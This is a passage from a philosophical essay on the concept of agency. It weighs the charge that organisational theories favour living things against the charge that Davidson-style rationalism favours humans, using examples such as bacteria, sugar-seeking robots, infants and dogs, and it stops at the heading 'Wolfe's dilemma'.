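The historian and philosopher Charles Wolfe pointed out in *Holism, Organicism and the Risk of Biochauvinism* (2014) that Di Paolo never defined "biochauvinism", so Wolfe suggested a definition. He sees it as a modern successor to vitalism, the belief in immaterial vital forces that the Vienna Circle attacked. Biochauvinism drops the forces and claims only that living beings, unlike tables and protons, are "ontologically specific, not to say special", meaning they are a distinct kind of thing.

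Wolfe's definition doesn't require excluding anything, so a biologist who thinks that life is a distinct kind of thing but accepts that robots act would be a biochauvinist in his sense and not in Block's. Wolfe applied the charge to organicists, who hold that organisms are wholes of a special sort, and named Varela, Rosen and the philosopher Evan Thompson. He exempted Moreno and Mossio because he found their work free of inflated metaphysical claims. He would also tolerate a little biochauvinism if it meant only that the details of a creature's body constrain its mind.

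*A Matter of Time* (2026) is more critical. It cites Maturana and Varela, and Moreno and Mossio, as examples of treating agency as a primitive feature that appears once matter crosses some fuzzy biological threshold. It argues that this risks "descriptive vitalism" unless they explain how agency could emerge gradually from simpler matter. "Primitive" is unfair to Moreno and Mossio, who define agency through closed sets of constraints, in which the constraints maintain one another, and who distinguish minimal agents from adaptive ones. Asking for a gradual account is still reasonable, because a set of constraints is either closed or not.

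In disputes about agency, "biochauvinism" is most useful as a term for denying agency to a system *only* because it is not biological enough. The charge is then a complaint about someone's reasons. A person could be right that a robot does not act and still be a biochauvinist, if they would have said the same whatever the robot was like inside.

### Privileging a substance

The simplest version of the charge is that organisational theorists care about what a system is made of:

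1. Whether a system is an agent depends on how its parts work together, and not on their material.
2. The parts of a machine could work together in the relevant way.
3. Organisational theorists deny agency to such a machine because it has the wrong material.
4. Therefore, they exclude it for a reason that has nothing to do with agency.

People often make this complaint about intelligence or consciousness in general. An essay from Antikythera, a think tank on the philosophy of technology, describes critics of AI as "implicitly granting natural substrates a kind of metaphysical power".

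In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes an argument about consciousness that could support the first premise. Sophisticated aliens have plausibly evolved in many places and from many materials. It would be a remarkable coincidence if only we, or we and a few others, were conscious, while the rest behaved just as intelligently without any experience. Once we allow some variation in material, he argues, anyone who excludes computer chips has to explain why that difference matters. The argument extends fairly easily to agency, since it would be at least as strange to think that aliens who build cities are not agents.

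Organisational theorists reject the third premise, because they say that they require a kind of process and not a material.

### Generalising from one sample

A critic might accept that the criteria mention no material and still object to how theorists arrived at them:

1. Theorists found their criteria by looking for what living organisms have in common.
2. All the organisms they could study share an ancestry and much of their chemistry, so in effect they are a single sample.
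3. Members of a single sample can share a feature because of their history, even if agency does not require it.
4. Therefore, the criteria give us no good reason to deny agency to a system of a different origin that lacks some of these features.

Block's Martians illustrate the third premise. A psychologist who knew only humans might conclude that thought requires a brain like ours, when ours is one of several designs that work. Block considers a "universal psychology" that would cover every creature with a mind, and expects its concepts to depend somewhat on which organisms we happened to discover first.

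One reply is that where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true. Everyone in this dispute, including those who would apply the word "agent" to machines, learned it from people and animals. Block himself remarks that sciences normally start from a rough, intuitive set of cases and revise it as they find laws that cover most of them. Starting from organisms would be a mistake only if theorists never went on to ask which features matter.

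There is some evidence that they did ask. Thompson (2011), in *Reply to Commentaries*, considers whether a living system needs a membrane, which every cell has. He decides it doesn't, because plants and insects have no skin and what matters is that the system produces and regulates its own functional boundary. Barandiaran and colleagues similarly leave out genes, and allow that a protocell could be an agent. Someone merely copying the features of their sample would have kept both membranes and genes.

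This reply has to work for each condition separately, and I think precariousness is the hardest case. Imagine an alien whose internal processes would each carry on indefinitely if all the others stopped. It explores caves, avoids traps and collects crystals. It fails the precariousness condition, so it is not an agent on Barandiaran and colleagues' account. Di Paolo writes that life without precarious conditions would be "indifferent permanence", and perhaps nothing could threaten this creature's existence. But it may still be acting when it collects crystals. All known organisms are precarious, but this may be a fact about the chemistry of life on Earth rather than a requirement for acting.

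### Breaking parity

According to the parity complaint, organisational theorists treat similar systems differently. Suppose an engineer builds a swimming robot that follows the same rule as *E. coli*, tumbling less often when the sugar concentration is rising. The robot runs on a battery and has no use for sugar.

1. The bacterium and the robot behave alike in the respects by which we normally recognise agents.
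2. If two systems are alike in those respects, we should call both of them agents or neither, unless they differ in some other way that is relevant to agency.
3. The fact that only the bacterium maintains itself is not relevant to agency.
4. Therefore, it is arbitrary to call only the bacterium an agent.

The best support for this argument is Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent. He contrasts it with two other stances. From the physical stance, we make predictions from the thing's physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it is for, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing how it works. The intentional stance is often more practical than either, and Dennett's classic example is a chess computer. Nobody could predict its moves by following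 the current through its circuits, but we can do fairly well by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules.

Dennett does not think there is a further question about whether the computer *really* has beliefs and desires. If the intentional stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour, and we could not in practice predict it as well without the stance, then the system has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. This also limits where the stance applies. Saying that a stone wants to reach the ground adds nothing to what we can predict from gravity. But the stance works equally well on the bacterium and the robot, and neither prediction depends on whether the system builds its own parts. If successful prediction is all there is to agency, then the third premise is true.

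Dennett later applied the approach widely within biology. With the biologist Michael Levin, he recommended it for parts of organisms as well as whole organisms in *How to understand cells, tissues and organisms as agents with agendas* (2020). In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin argues that the right description depends on the job, so an orthopaedic surgeon should accept that the body works like a machine but a psychotherapist should not.

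Thompson and Dennett argued about this directly in 2011, when the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published commentaries on Thompson's book *Mind in Life*. Dennett's *Shall we tango?* (2011) praised the ideas Thompson defended as "valuable correctives" but denied that they were revolutionary. According to Thompson, Dennett also maintained that a system does not need autonomy to make sense of its world, and that large molecules are already agents. His examples were DNA-proofreading enzymes and motor proteins, which he called "little porters" that carry freight through the cell "to where it is needed".

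Thompson replied that "agency requires more than causally orchestrated behaviour". If it didn't, he argued, planets going round the sun and sugar forming crystals would be agents too. He then gave Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions for agency (individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity). Bacteria that swim towards food meet these conditions, but motor proteins don't.

This reply to Dennett is too quick, because he can exclude planets without adopting the three conditions. We gain nothing by crediting Mars with a desire to stay in orbit, since physics already predicts where it will be. Many possible requirements, such as learning or flexible pursuit of a goal, also fall between orderly motion and self-maintenance. Thompson's examples show that agency requires more than orderly motion, but not that it requires self-maintenance.

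However, Dennett's own example supports Thompson. The motor protein carries freight that the cell needs, and nothing goes wrong for the protein if it delivers to the wrong place. We can describe the protein as having a goal, but to explain why it has that goal rather than another, we have to mention the larger system that makes the protein and relies on it. Thompson makes a similar point about the design stance. He agrees that it is often useful for describing organisms, but thinks it hides the fact that they produce and maintain their own organisation.

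Some of the disagreement is about the word "autonomy". For Thompson, a system is autonomous if it sustains itself in the way a cell does. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) starts instead from the engineer's notion of degrees of freedom, roughly the number of different ways a thing can vary. A robotic arm with many joints has many degrees of freedom but no autonomy in Thompson's sense, so the two could agree about everything the arm does and still disagree about whether it has any autonomy.

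Di Paolo complains that advocates of parity between inner and outer processes run a kind of "equal opportunities" policy without saying what the processes are candidates for. A defender of organisational criteria should answer the parity argument in the same way. The bacterium and the robot are equally good at finding sugar, but it doesn't follow that they are equally good candidates for agency, unless agency consists in doing things like finding sugar. It isn't necessarily prejudice to give different statuses to things that appear alike, as when we deny that a perfect forgery of a banknote is money.

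Block suggests that if our only reason for thinking a system has a mind is that someone built it to outwardly resemble us, then differences in how it works inside are a reason for doubt. The same reasoning could apply to a robot built to copy a bacterium. This principle supports examining how a system works inside, but it does not show that we should look for self-maintenance.

Defenders still have to say why self-maintenance is relevant, and they seem to have two ways to do so. The first is to claim that self-maintaining systems can do things that other systems can't. If so, the first premise would fail if we watched for long enough. For example, *E. coli* can switch to lactose when glucose runs short, while the robot keeps swimming until its battery is flat. But the engineer could give the robot a second food detector and a spare battery, so defenders would need an ability that no engineer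 could add without also making the robot maintain itself. Schwitzgebel points out that people who argue this way about consciousness have to show that the ability is necessary for consciousness and that ordinary computers could not realistically achieve it, both of which are hard to show.

The other way, which Di Paolo and Thompson mainly take, is to argue that the two systems differ even if they always behave alike, because the bacterium has something at stake. *E. coli* sometimes swims towards a chemical that it cannot use, just as the robot might. Defenders can say that the bacterium is then making a mistake by its own standard, whereas the robot can fail only by its owner's. I think this difference is real, and it is enough to show that the distinction is not arbitrary. But someone who thinks that agency depends on what a system can do will reply that the difference is in who benefits,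 and that a servant who works entirely for someone else's benefit still acts. The argument therefore depends on whether an agent must be the source of the standard it acts by.

### Listing the traits of life

Wolfe's main objection is to what he calls a "laundry list" of the properties of life. Applied to agency, it goes as follows:

1. The organisational criteria are a list of properties that organisms have.
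2. Nobody has explained why these properties matter to agency and others do not.
3. For each property on the list, some non-living system has it or can imitate it.
4. Therefore, the list does not justify reserving agency for organisms.

Wolfe has several reasons to distrust lists of life's essential features. The lists change over time. The traditional one included self-preservation, self-reproduction, self-repair and self-regulation, and a more recent one includes sex, immune responses, life cycles and about a dozen other items. Some eminent biologists have decided that there is no such thing as life over and above living things and their chemistry. If they are right, a list of its essential features has nothing to describe. Wolfe also doubts that any item will stay exclusive to organisms. He jokes that one thinker's homeostasis always ends up as another's homeostat, a machine that imitates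 it. Similarly, a special kind of balance that one theorist sees in hearts and termite mounds may be found by another in storms and traffic jams.

The charge of biochauvinism clearly applies to some views. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a "biological analogy" stance, on which the more a system resembles living organisms, the more seriously we should take its potential for consciousness. The stance doesn't specify whether the resemblance that matters is in neural architecture, bodily regulation or evolutionary history. Someone who held it would have no principled way to judge a machine that resembled organisms in only one of these respects.

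Organisational theorists have a better answer. Di Paolo rejects checklists as firmly as Wolfe does, and his conditions depend on one another in a way that sex and immune responses don't. A system that was not precarious would not need adaptivity to counter any tendency to run down, and without a self-maintaining network there would be no system to run down. This also answers the worry about storms, which may sustain themselves for a while but, like candle flames, are not adaptive. So the third premise may hold for each property separately, even though no known storm or traffic jam has them all.

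Wolfe seems to accept something like this, since he includes organisational closure among the items on such lists and yet excuses Moreno and Mossio. He objects to those who use a list to prove that life is unique. But even a tightly connected set of conditions needs some link to agency. The parts of a bicycle also depend on one another, and it does not follow that bicycles are the only real vehicles. The answer to the second premise has to come from the argument that only a self-maintaining system has something at stake, which brings us back to the dispute about parity.

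### What a principled criterion would need

We can turn these objections into four tests. A criterion that passes them may still be mistaken, and so might be chauvinist in Block's sense, but it would be hard to dismiss as prejudice.

The first requirement for a principled criterion is a reason that does not depend on the verdicts we want. A good check is whether someone could accept the reason before knowing which systems it would exclude. "An agent must have something at stake in what it does" passes, because it is a claim about acting that people can debate without mentioning machines. "Agents are the kind of thing that bacteria are and robots are not" fails because it already specifies which systems to include and exclude.

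Proponents should also apply the criterion equally to every system. If a robot is not an agent because it doesn't maintain itself, then nothing else that fails to maintain itself is an agent either, even if it is biological. Thompson applies the criterion this way when he denies agency to DNA, enzymes and motor proteins, which a biochauvinist would be tempted to count as agents because they are parts of living cells.

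Third, the criterion should be open to non-biological cases. Thompson agrees with Dennett that AI systems could in principle explore the world and devise their own categories, provided that someone designs them to be autonomous in his sense. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports that Milinkovic and Aru take a similar position on consciousness. They think that consciousness may require a biological style of computation that is hybrid, inseparable across scales and grounded in the system's use of energy, but they allow that other materials could support it. Such concessions mean little if the conditions are so detailed that only a cell could meet them. The test should therefore require a description of what a machine would have to do to qualify, in terms that an engineer could check. A common set of measures would help, such as the one *Cognition spaces* (2026) proposes for comparing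 natural, artificial and hybrid systems by how they are organised and how they handle information.

Finally, the criterion should help us explain or predict things we would otherwise miss. Dennett objected to Thompson that the theory of autopoiesis predicts nothing in biology that earlier theorists had not already understood. Thompson replied that it had guided research on the origins of life, including experiments with self-reproducing chemical droplets as models of early cells, as well as computer simulations of self-producing systems. That is a fair defence of autopoiesis as a theory of minimal life. But a chemist could run those experiments without calling a droplet an agent, so defenders of the organisational criteria still need to show what we gain by using them to decide which systems act.

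## Anthropocentric rationalism: the countercharge

Defenders of organisational criteria can make their own charge of chauvinism against rationalists. If it is a mistake to require that an agent resemble an organism, it may also be a mistake to require that it resemble an adult human who forms beliefs, weighs reasons and speaks. "Anthropocentric rationalism" is a descriptive label for views that make the second requirement, not the name of a school. Among critics of such views, Di Paolo writes of human chauvinism, the philosopher Fermín Fulda of a Cartesian conception of agency, and Pamela Lyon, who works on the biology of cognition, of "anthropogenic" approaches. Whether the complaint is fair depends on whether rationalists have an argument for their requirement.

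### The argument from surprise

The best-known argument comes from Davidson, in *Racionalne životinje*, a Bosnian translation of his 1982 paper "Rational Animals". He calls a creature rational if it has propositional attitudes, which are states such as belief, desire and intention whose content a whole sentence can express. These attitudes may be muddled or absurd, so a person who reasons badly still counts as rational. Snails and week-old babies do not, because they lack propositional attitudes.

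Davidson begins with a story from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but the cat swerves and climbs a maple instead. The dog misses this and barks up at the oak. Malcolm says that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson asks exactly which thought this is. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person could think that the cat climbed the oak without thinking that it climbed the oldest tree in sight, or the reverse, but nothing seems to settle which of these thoughts the dog has. It is also unclear whether the dog has thoughts about trees at all, unless it believes many general things about them, such as that they grow, need soil and water, and burn.

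Davidson admits that this makes language look important without proving that thought requires it. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), points out that even if thoughts and sentences share a feature, such as definite content, something other than language might have it too. For example, a creature might think in an inner code that it never speaks.

The main argument is more ambitious:

1. A creature with any propositional attitude has beliefs.
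2. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
3. A creature has the concept of belief only if it has a language.
4. Therefore, a creature with any propositional attitude has a language.

The first premise is the least controversial. To hope or fear that the cat climbed the oak, you need some beliefs about cats and oaks.

To support the second premise, Davidson imagines believing there is a coin in his pocket, then emptying the pocket and finding no coin. To be surprised, he must notice that the world differs from what he believed, not just have one belief and then another. Noticing this takes a belief about his earlier belief. Davidson then claims that any creature with a general stock of beliefs must be capable of this kind of surprise, and so must have the concept of belief. He does not claim that every thought comes with a second thought about it.

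The third premise depends on what the concept of belief involves. A belief can be true or false, so anyone who has the concept understands that how things are does not depend on what they think. Davidson argues that conversation is enough to give a creature this idea, because two speakers can disagree only about a world they share. He needs the stronger claim that nothing else could do so, but he admits he does not know how to prove it and offers an analogy instead. Someone fixed to one spot could see an object's direction but could not work out its distance. If they could move, they could take a second bearing and calculate the distance. Similarly, he suggests, a creature gets the idea of an objective world by comparing its own responses to a thing with another creature's, and language provides the line that connects the two creatures.

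To extend the argument from thought to agency, a rationalist needs to add that an agent must do at least some things intentionally, for reasons that its beliefs and desires supply. Davidson's theory of action provides this premise, because it ties every action to something the agent intends. On this theory, a dog without beliefs would perform no actions.

### Infants and a solitary superdog

Roskies focuses on what it means to have the concept of belief. On a demanding reading, this requires understanding that other people can have false beliefs, which many psychologists think children first do at about four. But two- and three-year-olds already tell us, for example, that they think the ball is under the bed. If they have beliefs without the concept, the second premise is false. Some experiments that do not rely on speech suggest that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk.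 If so, the third premise is false.

On a less demanding reading, the concept requires only understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Surprise would be good evidence of that understanding, and Roskies argues that infants show surprise. In one experiment, the psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy, put it behind a screen, and then put a second toy behind the screen. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two.

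A follower of Davidson can reply that staring longer is not the kind of surprise he had in mind. Davidson allowed that a creature could tell colours apart, learn skills and change its behaviour to stay alive without grasping the difference between what it believes and what is true. An infant might register a mismatch in the same unreflective way. This reply saves the third premise but weakens the second. If an infant can expect two toys and react to finding one without having the concept of belief, it is no longer obvious that such expectations are not beliefs.

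Roskies also doubts the analogy with taking bearings. Two creatures could compare their responses by doing things together, without speaking. A creature would also have to see the other as part of an external world before it could use the other's responses as a second bearing, so the idea of an external world cannot come from the comparison.

Davidson also discusses an example that is a problem for him. The philosopher Donald Weiss imagined Arthur, a sort of superdog from another planet who lives alone on Earth and has no language. Arthur heats a shiny metal in his fire and finds it no easier to hammer. He tries again more slowly, paces up and down, and sits still for fifteen minutes. Then he leaps up and builds a much bigger fire, after which the hammering works. Davidson ignores the loaded words in Weiss's description, but agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has reflective thoughts.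 Since Arthur has no language, Davidson has to say that he is not surprised, however he behaves, and only the unproved third premise supports this.

Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, reads Davidson as making a weaker claim, that we can never confirm that creatures without language think. In her example, a dog called Fido wags his tail when his owner, who is also the President of the United States, comes home. Countless sets of beliefs would explain the wagging, and we cannot tell which is Fido's. This conclusion is easier to defend, but it is hard to find in "Rational Animals", where Davidson says that only creatures with language can think. The two readings have different consequences for agency, because if Couto is right, Fido may well be acting on beliefs we cannot identify.

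### Action as self-constitution

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard connects reason and action in a way that leaves more room for animals. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she holds that a movement is an action only if it comes from the agent as a whole, not just from some force in her or on her. An agent therefore needs a certain unity. People do not get this unity automatically, because they are aware of their impulses and can ask whether to follow them. An angry person can step back and ask whether her anger is a reason to shout. By answering such questions on principle, she makes herself into a single agent who is the author of her actions. Korsgaard calls this self-constitution.

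Korsgaard thinks two of Kant's principles are unavoidable for anyone in this position. One is to take the means to your ends, because otherwise you would not be effective. The other is to act only on principles that could serve as universal laws, because otherwise the movement would not really be yours.

Korsgaard grants that other animals act too. Their instincts determine how they respond to what they perceive, as principles do for people. Because these instincts are part of the animal's own nature, a cat that pounces on a mouse is the source of its own movement. Korsgaard even describes living things much as organisational theorists do, as constantly making themselves into what they are. A giraffe, for example, keeps making itself into a giraffe by eating leaves and turning them into giraffe tissue. The giraffe's instincts already give it a unity that a person has to achieve through reasoning.

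Korsgaard's view is therefore rationalist about human agency but not about agency in general. The countercharge applies to those who say that only things that reason can act, so it mostly does not apply to her view.

### The case against starting with humans

The countercharge goes as follows:

1. Rationalists arrive at their conditions by examining adult humans, who deliberate, speak and explain themselves.
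2. What is distinctive of adult humans may belong to one special form of agency and not to agency as such.
3. Some creatures that lack these features still do things, and do not merely have things happen to them.
4. Therefore, accounts that demand these features of every agent mistake a special form of agency for the whole.

Stankozi (2023), in *A Hermeneutical Back-and-Forth Between Different Approaches to Agency*, explains the first two premises using Lyon's (2006) distinction between anthropogenic approaches, which start from the human version of an ability, and biogenic approaches, which start from how organisms first came to have it. Stankozi thinks anthropogenic approaches tend to make the criteria for agency too strict, because a bacterium looks like mere chemistry next to a person. In her view, biogenic approaches tend to make them too loose, because the same bacterium looks remarkably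 capable next to a copper statue turning green. She compares this to judging a child, who seems immature beside an adult and accomplished beside a baby.

Stankozi criticises both sides equally. She complains that biogenic researchers use words such as "need" and "sense" loosely, and rarely ask when a process is something the organism does. She recommends moving back and forth between the approaches. This is good advice about how to do research, but it does not tell us what to conclude about the bacterium after making both comparisons, because opposite biases cancel out only if they are about equally large.

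Di Paolo objects to the test that extended-mind theorists Clark and Chalmers use. They count something outside the head as part of a person's thinking if we would readily call it that were it inside. The test doesn't require brain tissue, so a paper notebook can qualify, but only if it does a job that we already recognise from human thought. Di Paolo concludes that the view is "still human-chauvinist at the functional, if not implementational, level". An animal whose abilities were unlike ours might do nothing that passed this test. Functionalists who accuse organisational theorists of favouring organisms should therefore check whether they drew their own list of functions from human thought.

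In *Natural Agency* (2017), Fulda argues that anyone who thinks agency presupposes cognition must treat bacteria either as fully cognitive, with something like beliefs, or as mere automata. He finds both views implausible because bacteria adapt too well to count as automata but lack the open-ended responsiveness of creatures that think. He instead defines agency as the capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities and dangers that an organism's surroundings offer it. A bacterium can then respond to a sugar gradient as an opportunity without believing anything about sugar.

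*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* describes a similar choice. If agency is a mental capacity, either few species have it, so it is of little use as a basic concept in biology, or we must attribute minds to organisms without nervous systems. A rationalist could accept the first option, because Davidson was not trying to give biologists a concept. They could also accept that bacteria are automata and add that some automata are very adaptable. But they would need another word for the difference between a bacterium that swims and one that the current carries along.

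In "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms" (2009), the philosopher Tyler Burge tries to say what that difference is. He counts a movement as action if it is coordinated behaviour by the whole organism that serves the organism's needs. A paramecium, a single-celled creature that swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface, acts in this sense, though Burge does not credit it with beliefs or even perception. Digestion also serves an organism's needs, but it is not action because a subsystem does it rather than the whole organism.

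Helen Steward sets stricter conditions for agency in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012). On her account, an animal is an agent if it settles, by moving its body, matters that were open until then, such as whether it goes left or right. It must also have some kind of point of view and simple states such as wanting or trying. A dog meets these conditions without language or reflection, but a bacterium probably does not. Steward also argues that nothing could settle anything if earlier events fixed everything that followed. The countercharge depends only on her point that dogs do things for which they have no articulate reasons, not on this claim about determinism.

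*Why people are atypical agents* (2002) makes the most radical proposal. It treats simple goal-directed systems that run on feedback, such as insects, as the standard examples of agents. On this view, people are agents only "by extension", in the same sense as countries or corporations, although Christian List and Philip Pettit think that some organised groups are literally agents. The proposal has some appeal if agents are things with stable goals, because an ant's goals stay much the same from day to day, whereas a person may resolve to save money on Monday and spend it all on Friday. But a thermostat is simpler than an ant and also runs on feedback, so simplicity cannot be the only reason to choose insects. Choosing the ant over both the thermostat and the person already assumes a good deal about what agency is.

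### What rationalists can say

Rationalists may reply that we want a concept of agency mainly to know whom to hold responsible. We blame someone for breaking a window only if she was able to consider reasons for and against breaking it. This is a plausible account of blame, but a three-year-old who throws a ball through the window has still broken it, even though we may excuse him, whereas nobody has broken it if the wind blows a branch through it. The ability to consider reasons seems to distinguish responsible agents from other agents, and we need the wider category before we can ask which agents are responsible. Davidson saw no reason for his view to make us less kind to creatures without thought or language, and suggested the opposite.

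Another reply is that calling a bacterium an agent is only a metaphor. Davidson gives the example of a heat-seeking missile. An observer who knows nothing about missiles may have no better way to explain its path than to suppose that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. In Dennett's terms, she takes the intentional stance. Davidson thinks she may be justified but is still wrong, because there is a better explanation. The missile moves as it does because its builders wanted to destroy aeroplanes. He concedes that animals are different, since their behaviour is much more varied and we often have no better way to explain it. But he says that such explanations have more structure than the animals' behaviour can support.

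One could try to extend the missile example to organisms by replacing the engineers with natural selection. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* develops this idea from the biologist Ernst Mayr, who compared a migrating bird to a programmed computer. Suppose an organism's behaviour *B* depends on its sensory inputs *Γ* according to some rule *f*, so that *B* = *f*(*Γ*). The paper argues that if natural selection shaped *f*, the organism causes its own behaviour no more than a robot lawnmower does.

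But the missile's builders really did want something, so we can trace its metaphorical desire to a literal one. Natural selection does not want anything, so if the bacterium's "desire" for sugar is a metaphor, no one else literally has that desire. "Wants sugar" may also be a metaphor while "swims" is literal, because a live bacterium turns its flagella and travels through the water, whereas a dead one drifts. The reply therefore works against people who attribute beliefs to bacteria. It also works against people who say that bacteria act, but only if all action requires belief, which is the point in dispute.

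*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* deals with the lawnmower by borrowing from the human case after all. People deliberate by weighing several goals and settling on a course of action. Natural selection cannot fix in advance what an organism should do in every situation, especially an uncertain or unfamiliar one, so the organism sometimes has to decide for itself. The paper applies this model to how animals choose mates and even to how *E. coli* swims, without supposing that bacteria have thoughts.

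The paper argues that no set of commands could cover such cases, citing a proof that some decision problems with incomplete information are undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve all of them. But an animal might get by with a rule of thumb that a computer could follow, so the proof doesn't show that the animal's behaviour is beyond any algorithm. Breaking a tie between possible outcomes isn't enough for agency either, since a pencil balanced on its point does that when it falls. The organism would differ from the pencil in weighing goals, so the theory needs a literal account of weighing.

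Rationalists can also say that every enquiry has to start somewhere, and that the clearest case is a sensible place to start. Nobody doubts that a person who decides to stand up and then does so is acting. Organisational theorists cannot object to this approach, since they defend their own reliance on organisms in much the same way. But a clear example may not be typical. Someone who learned about flight from passenger jets might conclude that flying requires an engine, and gliders show that it doesn't. Davidson at least argued for his condition and did not simply infer it from the human case. His argument is incomplete, though, and we cannot fill the gap by observing that every clear example of a believer has a language, because that is true only if we have already decided that dogs and infants are not clear examples.

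Davidson anticipated the charge of anthropocentrism. He called the complaint fair but said it should not be directed at him, because he was only describing certain concepts. He found it unsurprising that human language has many ways to distinguish people from other creatures, and he compared this to the old story, now widely regarded as a myth, about how many words the Inuit have for snow. This admission undermines his argument, because a large vocabulary for snow reflects what its speakers care about. If people have shaped the concept of belief to make themselves seem special, we may learn more about people from studying it than about whether dogs act.

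### Are the two charges symmetrical?

Both charges are that someone has turned a feature of their favourite example into a condition for all agency. If organisational theorists can answer the charge of prejudice by giving a reason that does not depend on the verdicts they want, and applying it equally to every system, Davidson should be able to do the same. He gives such a reason, and he applies it to human babies as well as to snails. He also does not rule out computers, and leaves open whether anything except their origin prevents them from being rational. His condition does not favour humans merely for being human, though it may still be chauvinist in Block's sense, because dogs may have the beliefs it denies them.

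Showing that rationalists are biased would not show that organisational criteria are principled. The two views disagree about quite different cases, so both could be wrong. The table is based on the assumption, made for comparison, that an agent must have propositional attitudes.

| System | Davidson's condition | Organisational criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Not an agent | Agent |
| Dog | Not an agent | Agent |
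| Week-old baby | Not an agent | Agent |
| Imaginary machine that has beliefs and a language but does not maintain itself | Agent | Not an agent |
| Thermostat | Not an agent | Not an agent |

The charges also differ in how far evidence could bear on them. Experiments with infants and animals can cast doubt on the claim that belief requires language, even if they do not refute it. It is harder to imagine an experiment that would show whether an agent must have something at stake, since the bacterium and the sugar-seeking robot might behave identically.

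Someone could be guilty of both biochauvinism and anthropocentric rationalism if they claimed, without arguing for either condition, that an agent must be alive and must reason as people do. These conditions exclude dogs as well as machines, and leave humans old enough to reason as the only agents that we know of. Combining the conditions is not a mistake in itself, but each needs its own defence because an argument for one does not support the other.

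A view on which agency comes in grades can avoid both charges. The philosopher Matthew Sims, as Stankozi reports, puts bacteria and people at opposite ends of a single continuum. Stankozi also identifies several dimensions of agency, such as rationality, freedom to choose and consciousness, each of which a system can have to some degree or not at all. On such a view, a bacterium can act without reasons, a dog can act on what it perceives and wants, and a person can also ask whether she should. A machine might rank high on some dimensions and low on others, so neither its material nor its unfamiliarity would settle in advance how much agency it has.

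Treating agency as a matter of degree still leaves some difficulties. A single scale with adult humans at the top could bring back the bias towards humans, which is a reason to use several scales. The theorist must also say what has no agency at all, or rocks will count as agents to some tiny degree. Davidson would object that beliefs come only in large networks, so there is a wide gap between having beliefs and having none, although he allows for borderline cases. His argument is a reason to expect a sudden jump where thought begins, but it does not show that only thinking things act.

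## Process and substance: does the defence hold?

Organisational theorists answer the charge that they privilege a substance by saying that they require a kind of process. They disagree about how far this separates agency from matter. Some have written that the material makes no difference once we know the organisation, whereas Di Paolo holds that a system's organisation depends on how its own material decays. If he is right, the defence cannot rest on relations alone.

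### The defence as an argument

The defence has three premises:

1. The organisational criteria mention only relations of dependence among processes or constraints.
2. Relations of this kind can hold in many different materials.
3. A criterion that things made of many different materials can meet does not privilege any one material.
4. Therefore, the organisational criteria do not privilege a substance.

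The idea that life depends on organisation is older than the debate about agency. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy wrote in 1933 that there is no "living substance", because "the characteristic of life is the organization of substances". No single compound makes a cell alive, so he located life in the system that the compounds form together. Wolfe quotes this with approval, then quotes two stronger statements less approvingly. Varela, who counted organisms as machines, wrote in 1979 that a machine's organisation consists of relations and has no connection with the physical properties of its components. Matter "is implied but does not enter per se". Rosen, whose relational biology describes an organism by what makes what within it, proposed in 1991 to "throw away the matter and keep the underlying organization".

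Bertalanffy's claim is weaker than Varela's and Rosen's. They seem to claim that the material contributes nothing once we have described the relations. Bertalanffy denies that life has a special ingredient, but this does not mean that any ingredient would do. We can tie a knot in string, rope or wire, and the definition of a knot mentions none of them, but we cannot tie one in water. If agency is like this, the second premise is true only of materials with certain properties.

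The stronger claim can lead to treating some computer programs as alive. Christopher Langton, who organised the first conference on artificial life, agreed with Bertalanffy that life is a property of how matter is organised and not of the matter itself. Boden (1998) reports in *Is Metabolism Necessary?* that he also hoped to create life in a "virtual medium", inside computers. An organisational theorist can reject this last step without making the matter itself a criterion for life. Rubin and colleagues' contested argument that closure is not computable would exclude programs on any computer, but Di Paolo excludes them for a different reason.

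### How decay brings matter back

Di Paolo's reason is precariousness, the fact that the processes in a living network would run down without the network. A cell, for example, has to replace the molecules its membrane loses, at the rate it loses them, so a cell with a different membrane would have to do different repairs. For Di Paolo, then, a precarious system uses up material, and the form of its activity also depends on how its own material tends to fall apart. He concludes that his view is at odds with functionalism, by which he means any account of how a system operates that is independent of the system's material.

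Di Paolo and Thompson, in *The Enactive Approach*, defend the same conclusion with an argument that we can set out as follows:

1. A functional description says what each process contributes to the system.
2. Precariousness is not a contribution. It consists in the fact that whatever allows a process to contribute would not last without the network.
3. A functional model can include decay, for example through a rule that lowers some quantity at every step, but the rule does not itself decay. In a truly autonomous system, whatever corresponds to the rule is precarious too.
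4. Therefore, a functional description can capture precariousness only in part.

The third premise makes a good point about models, but the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Functionalists can appeal to what would happen to a thing as well as to what it does. Glass, ice and eggshell are all fragile because they would break if dropped. Precariousness is the same kind of property. A process is precarious if it would stop without the network, and this could be true of processes in many materials. The argument does rule out systems whose basic workings would carry on regardless, so it counts against functionalists who think that running the right program is enough for agency, but not against those who think only that things made of different materials can be agents.

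The form of a cell's activity depends on its material, but this matters only if we describe the activity in great detail. Archaea, single-celled organisms that look much like bacteria, build their membranes from chemically different fats. Described in enough detail, an archaeon and a bacterium therefore have different organisations, but nobody would conclude that only one of them can be an agent. The criteria must be general enough to cover both, and at that level they require only that each cell counters the decay of its own parts, whatever those parts are.

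### Wolfe's dilemma

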